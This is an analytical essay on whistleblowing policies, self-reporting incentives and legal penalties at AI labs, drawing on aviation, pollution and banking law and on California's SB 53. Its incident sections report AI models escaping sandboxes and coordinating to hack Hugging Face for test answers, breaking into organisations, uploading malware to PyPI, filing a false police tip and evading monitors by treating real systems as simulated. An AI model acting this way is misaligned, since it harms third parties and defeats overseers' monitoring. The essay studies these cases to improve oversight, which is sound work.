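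Making AI use visible can also lead people to rely on AI less and work less accurately. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers to categorise images with the help of AI recommendations. An evaluator would help decide who got a second, better-paid job. When freelancers knew the evaluator could see how often they followed the AI, they switched to its answer in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% when the evaluator couldn't see. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%.

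The freelancers knew the evaluator had been told to judge them on expected accuracy, so following good advice should have helped them. Telling them the evaluator knew their strong track records made no difference. They had some reason to be cautious, because when some of them later evaluated others, they penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer.

Keeping reports away from the people who decide on pay is therefore as important day to day as it is during an amnesty. Where possible, an employer should also remove names before anyone reviews an incident. The engineers at Microsoft rated identical code as worse when it was labeled as a junior colleague's work, and they might judge a junior colleague's mistake more harshly too.

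### Oneself, a colleague or the company

The protection a person needs depends on whom she is reporting.

| Subject of the report | What the reporter has to fear | Most useful protection |
|---|---|---|
| Herself | A sanction, and looking careless or dependent on AI | A written promise of leniency, and a recipient who isn't her manager |
| A colleague | Hostility from the team, and questions about her own conduct | Confidentiality, and leniency for her own minor violations |
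| The company | Dismissal, legal action and damage to her career | A recipient outside the company, legal protection and financial security |

Aviation's reporting system is designed mainly for people who report themselves. They already know what happened and who did it, so a promise of leniency can be precise.

Someone who reports a colleague needs no amnesty unless she has broken the same rule, but she probably has if most of the team uses a forbidden chatbot. If she reports a colleague for uploading payroll data, an investigator who reads the team's logs may also find her prompts. An employer should promise not to pursue minor violations discovered this way. The reporter may also be mistaken or acting on a grudge, which is a reason to prefer confidential reports to anonymous ones, because an investigator can go back to her with questions.

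Leniency doesn't help someone who reports the company, and internal confidentiality may not help her much if the leadership is the problem. She needs someone outside the company who can act on her report. The findings on unemployment benefits are most relevant to her because they concern complaints to a regulator.

Reporting a problem internally doesn't ensure that the company will tell anyone else. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) examined 94 cases of harm that hospitals had recorded in their own systems. Federal or state rules required the hospitals to report 15 of these to the authorities, and they reported five. Confusion about the rules probably explains some of the failures to report. But two of the cases that hospitals didn't report to their states had contributed to a patient's death. The staff who recorded those cases may have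 assumed that the hospital would pass them on.

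## What do the reporting rules and incidents at AI labs show?

Anthropic and OpenAI both let staff report safety problems anonymously and forbid retaliation, but neither seems to promise leniency to people who report their own violations. A more basic problem in their 2026 incidents was that the labs often didn't know anything had gone wrong. Neither company appears to have credited a staff hotline with uncovering any of these incidents.

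### Two reporting policies

OpenAI published its first reporting policy in October 2024, after criticism of its non-disparagement agreements. The current version, *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026), covers workplace conduct, business practices and the safety of the company's technology. Anthropic has had an anonymous line for reporting breaches of its safety framework since 2024, when *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* described it as new. Anthropic didn't publish the rules for using the line until December 2025.

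Those rules are narrower than OpenAI's. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI company insiders who raise concerns, reviewed them in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). AIWI says they cover only suspected noncompliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic handled other misconduct under unpublished policies.

| | Anthropic (December 2025) | OpenAI (January 2026) |
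|---|---|---|
| Scope | Suspected breaches of the safety framework | Misconduct of any kind, and AI safety concerns |
| Anonymity | Reports go through an outside company's platform | Reports go through a line that hides the reporter's identity and lets OpenAI reply |
| Who handles a report | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer | An investigation team for misconduct, or the compliance team for safety concerns |
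| Board | The officer regularly updates the board on substantial cases, under the framework's October 2024 version | The compliance team may escalate safety concerns to a board committee |
| Retaliation | Forbidden | Forbidden, with penalties up to dismissal |

In December 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who also led the company's scientific work. An engineer who thought the company had tested a model too hastily would therefore have reported to someone with a large stake in the company's research. Reporting anonymously would have protected her without making him impartial. Anthropic does promise to use internal and external reviews to check how well the policy is working, which AIWI believes no other leading AI company had publicly done.

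At OpenAI, the compliance team coordinates the process for raising concerns. AIWI welcomes this in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) because the legal department, whose duty is to protect the company, used to have more control. But AIWI couldn't tell how independent the compliance team is from the lawyers and executives. It also found no commitment in the policy to give directors the quarterly reports that California law requires, although OpenAI may provide them anyway.

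### Misconduct and safety concerns at OpenAI

OpenAI sorts reports into two categories, misconduct and AI safety concerns. Misconduct includes intentional violations of its policies on developing, testing and using AI safely. A credible allegation of misconduct leads to an investigation and possibly to discipline. An AI safety concern is a good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could cause harm. The compliance team reviews the concern with experts to check that the right people are making the decision and have enough information. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation.

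This makes sense for many safety questions. Two competent researchers can disagree about whether a model needs another month of testing, and an investigator couldn't find out who was right by interviewing them. Treating all such disputes as accusations would also discourage people from raising them.

It makes less sense for noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI gives as an example of a safety concern. Suppose an engineer reports that the company released a model before finishing a test that the framework required. Whether that happened is a question of fact. But the compliance team could close the case without deciding whether senior leaders had broken the framework, once it established that they knew about the missing test and chose to go ahead. If the engineer thinks the leaders broke the framework deliberately, she would do better to report misconduct.

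An OpenAI employee who reports a colleague's false expenses claim would probably get a faster answer than one who reports a dangerous model. The company aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and to provide an update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances. For a safety concern, it promises an anonymous reporter only that the compliance team will follow up and say when the review has finished.

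OpenAI could apply the same deadlines to both categories and add a same-day reporting route for problems that someone could still stop. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists a similar emergency alerting system for potentially harmful uses of its services, alongside the anonymous line and a forum for suggesting safety improvements.

### Reporting your own violation

OpenAI's policy does not promise a lower sanction to people who report their own violations, and AIWI's account of Anthropic's policy mentions no such promise. Both policies seem written for people who report a colleague or the company.

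OpenAI's protection against retaliation does little for an engineer who admits she skipped a sandbox check, because it forbids punishing her for the report but not for the skipped check. OpenAI also excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation, so a poor performance review would be hard to challenge.

People who make honest mistakes are safer from discipline, because a violation of OpenAI's AI policies counts as misconduct only if it was intentional. Just culture draws finer distinctions. An engineer who skips a check because it has never found anything has skipped it intentionally, so OpenAI could discipline her, whereas just culture would recommend coaching. Investigators also take their findings to a manager before deciding on any discipline. If that manager set the deadline that led her to skip the check, he has a reason to blame her.

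Either lab could fix this with a short addition to its policy, promising that anyone who reports her own breach of an operating procedure within a day will face nothing worse than coaching, unless she meant to do harm or knew she was creating a serious danger. This promise would weaken deterrence only slightly for violations that the lab would rarely discover on its own. The incidents of 2026 suggest that many problems in labs' tests are hard to discover.

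### What other labs make public

As of January 2026, AIWI reported that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their whistleblowing policies. But in late 2025, Google DeepMind had told a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, that its policy was public, and pointed to Google's code of conduct. It added that several internal policies also cover whistleblowing, so outsiders can read only part of the rules.

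In the same survey, xAI reported much weaker protection than the others. Its policy covered violations of the law but not of the company's own safety framework. It allowed anonymous reports but specified no technical measures to protect the reporter's identity, and it had no deadlines and no defined penalties for retaliation. Google DeepMind said it had deadlines for acknowledging, updating and resolving reports, and that staff could go to regulators if it missed them. The Chinese lab Z.ai declined to answer.

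OpenAI told the institute that it had no deadlines, then introduced some within months. Questions from outsiders may have contributed to the change, but OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun revising its policy before receiving AIWI's criticisms. None of the institute's 16 questions was about whether labs offer leniency to people who report themselves. Adding one would be an easy way to find out, and might prompt a lab to consider offering it.

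All four labs that answered said the people who handle reports can investigate senior management and hire outside experts without permission. The labs were describing themselves, and staff have reasons to be cautious. According to figures AIWI cites from the US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), about 75% of successful whistleblowers had reported internally first, but people who had done so made up 95% of the retaliation cases.

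A rough comparison of the two figures suggests that people who reported internally were about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who went straight to the regulator. The ratio is only a rough guide because one figure covers successful cases and the other covers retaliation cases. It is plausible that internal reporters face more retaliation, since an employer can't easily retaliate against someone whose report it doesn't know about. AIWI recommends consulting an independent lawyer before raising a serious concern internally.

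Labs also publish very little about how often staff use these channels. AIWI notes that Anthropic has informally shared some of this information with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Regular figures would be more useful if they included how long the lab took to respond and what share of the staff who made reports still worked there a year later, compared with similar colleagues.

### How the 2026 incidents came to light

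In October 2024, Anthropic published the first list of its own shortfalls after reviewing how well it had followed its framework. Besides the evaluations it finished three days late, the company said it had been unclear about where to record changes to provisional tests. It also thought standard prompting techniques might have slightly improved its models' performance in some evaluations. The incidents of 2026 were more serious than these minor lapses, and most went unnoticed for weeks or months.

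| Incident | When it happened | How the lab found it | When the lab found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | July 11 | Several internal warnings, which it didn't connect in time | About July 18 |
| Claude models break into three organisations | From April | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | July 24 |
| A Claude model breaks into further systems | January | Gathering records for METR | August |
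| A Claude model sends police a false tip | July 18 | The company's own test logs | September 28 |

OpenAI's models were supposed to work in isolated sandboxes, but many of them reached a shared message board and coordinated an attack to get the answers to a test. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) describes the chances OpenAI had to stop them.

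In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On June 27, another team followed up on an automated security flag and found more evidence. On July 5, an outage on the message board triggered a security incident. The models attacked Hugging Face six days later, and OpenAI took another week to work out what was happening. It made the intrusion public on July 21.

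People at OpenAI had therefore noticed part of the problem about six weeks before the attack. The crash that led to aviation's reporting system also came six weeks after the near miss. In both cases, someone had seen a warning, but it didn't prevent the disaster.

OpenAI's reporting policy would probably not have changed this. It asks staff to escalate safety concerns that ordinary discussion isn't resolving. Someone who had already told a colleague about an odd log entry would have had little reason to think anyone was ignoring it. A more useful rule would make one named person responsible for every report of forbidden internet access and require her to write down why she closed each one. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found that OpenAI's own technical report offered little help with such lessons and contained little reflection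 on decision-making or safety culture.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic began its review on July 23 and stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day. By July 24, it had found the three break-ins among the 141,006 test runs, and it notified the organisations on July 27. The two it could reach at first had not noticed anything.

During one of the break-ins, a Claude model uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of code. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 real computers had installed it. But Anthropic learned what its model had done only when it searched its own records.

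The review took about a day to find incidents that had gone unnoticed for up to three months. Before then, Anthropic had generally checked only a sample of such records. A random 1% sample of the runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six that caused the damage, and a 10% sample would have had a 47% chance. Random audits work well for estimating how often people break a common rule, but a lab needs software that searches every record to find rare and dangerous violations.

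### What the first search missed

The July review was incomplete because the AI agent used to search for relevant records missed a set of runs that also had internet access. In September, Anthropic said it had found these runs in August while assembling records for METR. They contained a fourth break-in, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Preparing for the outside review had therefore improved the record before the reviewers began work.

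Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four break-ins and no others of similar severity.

The first search found three break-ins and the second found four, including the original three. The method for estimating unreported incidents therefore gives a total of 3 × 4 / 3, or four, which suggests that none is missing. This is weak evidence because the numbers are tiny and both searches relied on AI to read the records, so they could have missed the same break-ins. Anthropic tested some of its newer monitors and found that they would have missed the PyPI attack because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the environment as a simulation.

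The same reasoning had misled Anthropic in July. The company initially described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than to misbehaviour by the models, which seemed to believe that the systems they attacked were simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models tended to dismiss strong evidence that the systems were real. It conceded that it should not have based such strong claims on the models' own statements.

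This correction made Anthropic's models look worse, so it is better evidence of candour than the admission about late evaluations in 2024. It also shows a drawback of disclosing quickly, since Anthropic published its first report within a week of finding the break-ins, before it had studied them properly. Waiting until September would have made the report more accurate, but other labs would have learned later that they should check their own tests. Publishing early and correcting later seems better, provided the correction is as prominent as the original report.

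### The false police tip

In another test, Anthropic instructed Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a made-up tip, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to submit anything destructive but had not forbidden submitting forms. The staff may not have broken any rule, and so may have had no violation to confess.

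Anthropic found the false homicide tip in its test logs on September 28, 72 days after Claude submitted it (Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026)). It notified the police on October 7 (CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026)) and published its findings two days later. The police called the delay unacceptable. They had not known about the tip, which their system had marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators (Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)).

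Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. But Anthropic then took nine days to tell the police, compared with three days to notify the victims of the July break-ins. The company was dealing with several cases involving government agencies and also briefed the White House, which may explain some of the difference. A fixed deadline, such as 72 hours from discovery, would help keep less urgent cases from waiting for the company to finish its wider investigation.

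The company has since switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring catches such behaviour. It also plans to publish regular reports on its models' conduct, with clear criteria for what it will report and when. OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September. Regular reporting should make it easier to notice if a lab stops disclosing problems.

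Staff reports seem to have mattered little in these incidents, but that is weak evidence against hotlines. Nobody at Anthropic or its testing partner knew that the internet connection was open, so nobody could have reported it. Companies may also keep quiet about the role of an anonymous report to protect the person who made it. Still, a lab can't rely on its staff to report events that only its logs record.

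A lab could test how well it detects such events by planting harmless fakes. Suppose it adds 20 records of simulated break-ins to its logs each quarter without telling the reviewers. If they find 12 within a week, the lab knows it is missing about 40% of the incidents that resemble its fakes. It can then check whether the software failed to flag the other eight or a person dismissed the flags, as happened with Anthropic's training environments.

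### Outside review and its limits

A lab that investigates itself may overlook its own mistakes or prefer not to publish them. OpenAI let outsiders examine the Hugging Face incident, which led to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR worked on it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

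Jackson and Ford describe how limited their access was. The three investigators had six days to examine well over a thousand long records of what the models did. Even at an hour per record, they could have read only 180 by working 10 hours a day. They relied heavily on an OpenAI model called Sol to analyse the rest, although Sol had been involved in the incident.

OpenAI also restricted the investigators to the period from June 26 to July 13. This left out the first warning, in late May, and most of the week in which OpenAI worked out what had happened. They couldn't use the unreleased model behind 95% of the agents. They received a much fuller set of data only near the end, and Greenblatt said it greatly changed their understanding of the incident. Their report is therefore better evidence of what the models did in those weeks than of why OpenAI failed to stop them.

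OpenAI may have had good reasons for some of these limits, such as security or a wish to publish quickly. It also deserves credit for inviting critics who might judge it harshly. But OpenAI chose its own investigators and decided what they could see. Cotra has argued that the public shouldn't have to depend on companies to volunteer for such investigations.

Anthropic agreed to broader terms for METR's review of its four break-ins. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks instead of six days, and both sides can agree to extend it. It covers records from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic employees to share confidential information with METR. Employees' accounts are especially valuable because logs can show that someone skipped a check but seldom show why. However, Anthropic still chose its reviewer, and employees may not speak freely if they fear that their managers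 will guess what they said.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) omits the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These redactions are reasonable while the weaknesses remain, but they prevent readers from checking Anthropic's judgement that the real-world impact was minimal. The false tip is an exception because the Philadelphia police made their own statement. They broadly supported Anthropic's view that little harm had resulted, but were clearly unhappy about the delay.

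Anthropic's safety framework includes provisions on redactions and outside reviewers' access, but they apply to its Risk Reports, and the company treats incident reports like October's as separate publications. Anthropic could extend these provisions to incident reports. It could also let METR read the unredacted version of October's report and say publicly whether the omissions change the overall picture. METR could publish a list of the records and interviews it asked for and didn't get, which wouldn't expose any victim's weaknesses.

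## Do legal penalties on companies make them more candid or less?

Legal penalties tend to make a company more candid if they are lower for violations that the company finds and reports itself. Without that reduction, penalties can give it a reason not to look for violations. The evidence comes mostly from theory, pollution law and banking. California's AI safety law took effect only in January 2026, and it doesn't reduce penalties for self-reporting.

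### Why a company might not look

A company that monitors its staff deters some violations, which reduces the fines it can expect. But monitoring also creates evidence of the violations that still happen, and the authorities may obtain that evidence through a subpoena or an employee. In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, Arlen (1994) argued that the extra fines from this evidence can outweigh the savings, in which case the company does better not to monitor.

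*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) illustrates this with an example that could describe an AI lab. Without monitoring, staff commit five violations a year and the authorities discover a fifth of them. With monitoring, staff commit three, but the authorities discover half. The table adds invented dollar amounts, and its last column shows what happens if the law reduces the fine for a lab that monitors and reports what it finds.

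| | No monitoring | Monitoring, full fine | Monitoring, reduced fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations a year | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Share the authorities discover | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Fine per discovered violation | $1 million | $1 million | $400,000 |
| Expected fines | $1 million | $1.5 million | $600,000 |
| Cost of monitoring | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Total cost to the lab | $1 million | $1.7 million | $800,000 |

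At the full fine, monitoring prevents two violations and costs the lab $700,000. A higher fine would increase that cost. If the fine were $10 million, the lab would expect to pay $10 million without monitoring and $15 million with it. The reduced fine solves the problem because monitoring then saves the lab $200,000.

Heavy fines alone would discourage only those safety measures that produce evidence. A sandbox that physically can't reach the internet prevents violations without recording any, so heavy fines give labs a good reason to build one. But the authorities can use logs of what models did in the sandbox to find out what went wrong. The same fines would therefore discourage labs from keeping logs, even though the incidents of 2026 became known largely through them.

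A lab that has found a violation faces the same choice as an employee deciding whether to confess. If the full fine is $1 million and the chance of discovery is 20%, hiding the violation costs $200,000 on average, which is less than the reduced fine of $400,000 for reporting it. Lawmakers could offer a larger discount for reporting, or raise the fine to $3 million for a violation that the lab found and hid, which would increase the expected cost of hiding to $600,000.

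Arlen and Kraakman would keep some penalty even for companies that monitor and report perfectly. A lab that paid nothing would have less reason to prevent violations or cut back on dangerous tests.

They also argue that a legal duty to monitor makes a company's threats to its staff more believable. Brokers may know that their firm records their calls but doubt that anyone listens. If the firm would pay a larger fine for not listening, the brokers have more reason to think somebody does. Employees who doubt that anyone reads their AI logs might respond the same way.

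The drawback is that a court or regulator has to judge whether the monitoring was good enough. Arlen and Kraakman think even a poorly specified duty is better than none, because it produces some monitoring. They are probably right, but a lab could get a reduced penalty for using software that looks thorough but misses the worst incidents.

### Discounts for polluters

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered companies this kind of discount since 1995 under its Audit Policy. It can waive the part of a penalty that reflects how serious the violation was. To qualify, a company must find the violation through its own systematic checks, disclose it promptly and correct it. A company that meets the other conditions but found the violation by chance gets 75% off that part of the penalty. The agency can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the law.

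The EPA also promises not to routinely request companies' audit reports, and not to recommend criminal prosecution of companies that qualify. Both promises address the fear that a company's own findings will be used against it.

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also shifted their attention away from these companies, which seems to have been justified. But in an earlier version of the study, Toffel and Short found strong evidence of these effects only at facilities with clean records, and none at those with a history of problems.

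The companies chose whether to disclose, so the study can't show that the discount caused the improvement. A factory that had just hired a better environmental manager might have disclosed more and polluted less even without the discount. Companies have also tended to use the policy for fairly minor violations, such as failing to file paperwork.

A similar discount might therefore lead AI labs to report many late evaluations but few dangerous tests. A regulator should not reduce its scrutiny of a lab with a poor record just because the lab has started reporting its own violations.

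### Bankers on WhatsApp

The closest parallel to shadow AI in company law is the use of private messaging at American banks. Financial firms must keep copies of their staff's business messages, but staff at many firms discussed business by text and WhatsApp on their own phones, where the firm couldn't record the messages.

In December 2021, JPMorgan's securities business agreed to pay $200 million because employees had discussed business on personal devices and the firm had not kept the messages. Of that, $125 million went to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the rest to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The SEC found that the practice was widespread and that managing directors and other supervisors did it too. By late 2024, the SEC had charged more than 100 firms with similar failures and imposed over $2 billion in penalties.

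Some banks then passed part of the cost on to their staff. The Financial Times reported in January 2023 that Morgan Stanley had fined employees between a few thousand dollars and more than $1 million each by taking back bonuses or cutting future pay. The amount depended on how many messages they had sent, how senior they were and whether they had received warnings.

Before the regulators acted, a bank gained from the deals its staff arranged on WhatsApp and had little reason to stop them using it. An employer whose staff work faster with a forbidden chatbot is in the same position. A fine on the company can change that by making the violation costly to the employer. At Morgan Stanley, where senior staff paid more, the fine probably also made the discipline fairer.

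The SEC was much more lenient with firms that reported themselves. Perella Weinberg, an investment bank, reported itself and paid $2.5 million in September 2023, while other firms that settled the same day paid between $8 million and $35 million. The firms differed in size, so these figures exaggerate the discount. A year later, Qatalyst Partners reported itself and paid no penalty, which is clearer evidence of leniency.

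Both firms settled well after the first fines and probably came forward partly because they expected the SEC to reach them eventually. Americans with secret Swiss accounts behaved similarly. It is also hard to know whether bankers have stopped using private messages or now hide them better, since the evidence is on their own phones.

### What California requires of AI labs

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) turned safety frameworks from promises into legal obligations. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

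| Duty | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| Follow the framework | Publish a safety framework and comply with it. Publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days |
| Be truthful | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, except in good faith and on reasonable grounds |
| Report incidents | Tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
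| Protect whistleblowers | Do not retaliate against staff responsible for managing the risk of such incidents when they report violations or catastrophic dangers. Give them an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates |

A violation of the first three duties can cost up to $1 million, depending on its severity. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. Amendments in September 2025 lowered the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. For a company covered by the main duties, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. If delaying a model by a month to finish a test would cost a lab $50 million, the fine alone would not be enough reason to wait.

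The law does not reduce penalties for a lab that reports itself, although the attorney general could choose to be lenient. It does keep incident reports out of public records, which makes filing one less embarrassing.

SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the lab discovers an incident, so a lab that doesn't look for incidents has none to report. The law partly closes this gap by requiring each lab to describe in its framework how it identifies incidents and to follow that process, but the lab decides how much searching to commit to.

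The whistleblower rules are stronger than the fines. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. These rules don't cover an engineer whose job doesn't involve managing such risks, but California's general whistleblower law can still protect her.

In Arlen and Kraakman's model, protecting whistleblowers makes hiding a known violation riskier, but it also makes looking for violations less attractive, because the findings are more likely to reach the authorities. The protection is still worthwhile on balance, since an employee can also report that the lab has stopped looking.

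### The first alleged violation

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity. The Midas Project said the framework required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

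OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model.

The Midas Project objected that OpenAI should have clarified its rules before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test for autonomy and relied on indirect tests and expert judgement. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

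OpenAI's clarification may have been sincere, but a company shouldn't be able to settle what its rule meant in the same document that announces the product.

The case also shows how caution can increase a lab's legal risk. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says the company treated the model as High without definitive evidence that it reached that threshold. If OpenAI had waited for proof, the Midas Project could not have made this accusation. A lab that expects cautious ratings to lead to accusations may start rating its models lower.

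### Why the July break-in was not reportable

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report that its models had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
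- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

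Nobody died or was injured in the July break-in, and the damage was far less than $1 billion, so only the rule on deception could have applied. The law excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, but OpenAI designed its evaluation to elicit hacking, so KQED may be overstating when it says the law expressly excludes that kind of evaluation. Even if the exclusion doesn't apply, the models must have deceived OpenAI in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely, and escaping through a software flaw isn't obviously deception.

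OpenAI may also have violated SB 53 by breaking its own safety framework. Two critics told Fortune (2026) that the models seemed to have reached the framework's "Critical" level, which requires certain safeguards before development can continue. If they were right and the safeguards were missing, OpenAI broke the framework, even though it had no duty to report the break-in.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models in training and testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This duty to monitor would fill much of the gap.

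*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the head of an AI control company who thinks the change could also protect OpenAI from smaller rivals, which would struggle to afford the monitoring. This concern is a reason to keep the revenue threshold for the most expensive duties, but a weak reason to leave large labs' tests unmonitored.

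### What happened to the labs that disclosed

OpenAI's disclosure did not protect it from legal trouble. On August 3, the attorneys general of 15 states sent the company a letter (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026) telling it to preserve its records of the break-in, any earlier intrusions and any concerns raised about its testing safeguards. They also demanded that it not punish whistleblowers.

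Investigators need the same records that a candid safety culture produces, so a lab's lawyers could respond by advising engineers to raise their worries in person rather than in writing. The letter also asked OpenAI to stop testing its models' ability to carry out complex attacks until it could show that the tests were safe. That request is reasonable when a sandbox leaks. But if labs stopped such tests altogether, their models would be just as dangerous without anyone knowing.

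California opened a formal investigation in August, served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, and sued the company in November. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit also calls the company a public nuisance. Neither accusation depends on whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the break-in, so labs may have more to fear from older laws than from SB 53's fines.

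The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported in October that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Axios reported that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month.

The White House has moved from voluntary promises towards compulsory reporting. In late September, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused government websites, the administration said AI companies must disclose and fix security incidents involving their models. Its statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration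 mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

A lab that has disclosed nothing could conclude from all this that it should search less thoroughly than Anthropic did. But Anthropic published its October findings after the FTC had begun its investigation, so the threat of liability hasn't silenced it yet. Anthropic may also have had little choice, because its models had left records outside the company: a tip with the police and 20 visa applications with the State Department. OpenAI was in a similar position, because Hugging Face had already detected the break-in and reported it to the FBI. An incident that left no trace outside the lab would be a better test of candour.

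The federal government may be moving towards lighter penalties for companies that report critical incidents. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says the White House's AI task force has urged agencies to limit these companies' regulatory liability. Emergent is a software company, not a news organisation. A request from the White House would not bind the states, so a lab that reported an incident to the federal government could still face a lawsuit in California.

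Congress was considering three major bills on advanced AI in early December 2026, according to the AI news site Transformer. One, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Liability alone would worsen the dilemma Arlen described, because every incident a lab found could expose it to a claim. But the bill would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, so finding incidents would depend less on the lab's willingness to look.

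### Do binding rules become vaguer?

If a lab must follow its own framework, it has a reason to write less in it, or to write less clearly. OpenAI's reply to the Midas Project shows how an unclear rule can help the company that wrote it. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, pointed out that SB 53 sets a very low bar, since a company can choose its own safety plan and change it as needed.

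Some of the timing fits this worry. Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause in February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect. KQED also cites a Future of Life Institute finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development.

But labs were loosening their promises before the law existed. In April 2025, five months before California's governor signed SB 53, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Competition would explain both OpenAI's change and Anthropic's, and Anthropic gave it as one of its reasons.

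Anthropic's rewrite loosened the company's promises about outcomes but added specific ones about procedure, such as publishing regular Risk Reports. A company would make these changes if it expected someone to enforce its promises, because it can control whether it publishes a report, but it would also make them if it had found its old promises impossible to measure.

Researchers could test the worry more directly. They could invent 50 situations and ask several lawyers, working separately, whether each would violate the version of each lab's framework from before January 2026 and the version from after. If the lawyers agreed on 40 of the 50 under the old version and only 25 under the new one, the framework would have become vaguer. Comparing labs that SB 53 covers with labs it doesn't cover would help separate the law's effect from competition's.

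The law could also give labs less reason to be vague. Courts often interpret an unclear insurance policy against the insurer, because the insurer wrote it. If they interpreted safety frameworks the same way, OpenAI would have gained nothing from an ambiguous rule. A lab could still clearly promise to do very little, so California would also need to set minimum requirements. It could start by requiring labs to search every record of tests run with reduced safeguards, and by reducing the penalties for violations they find and report.
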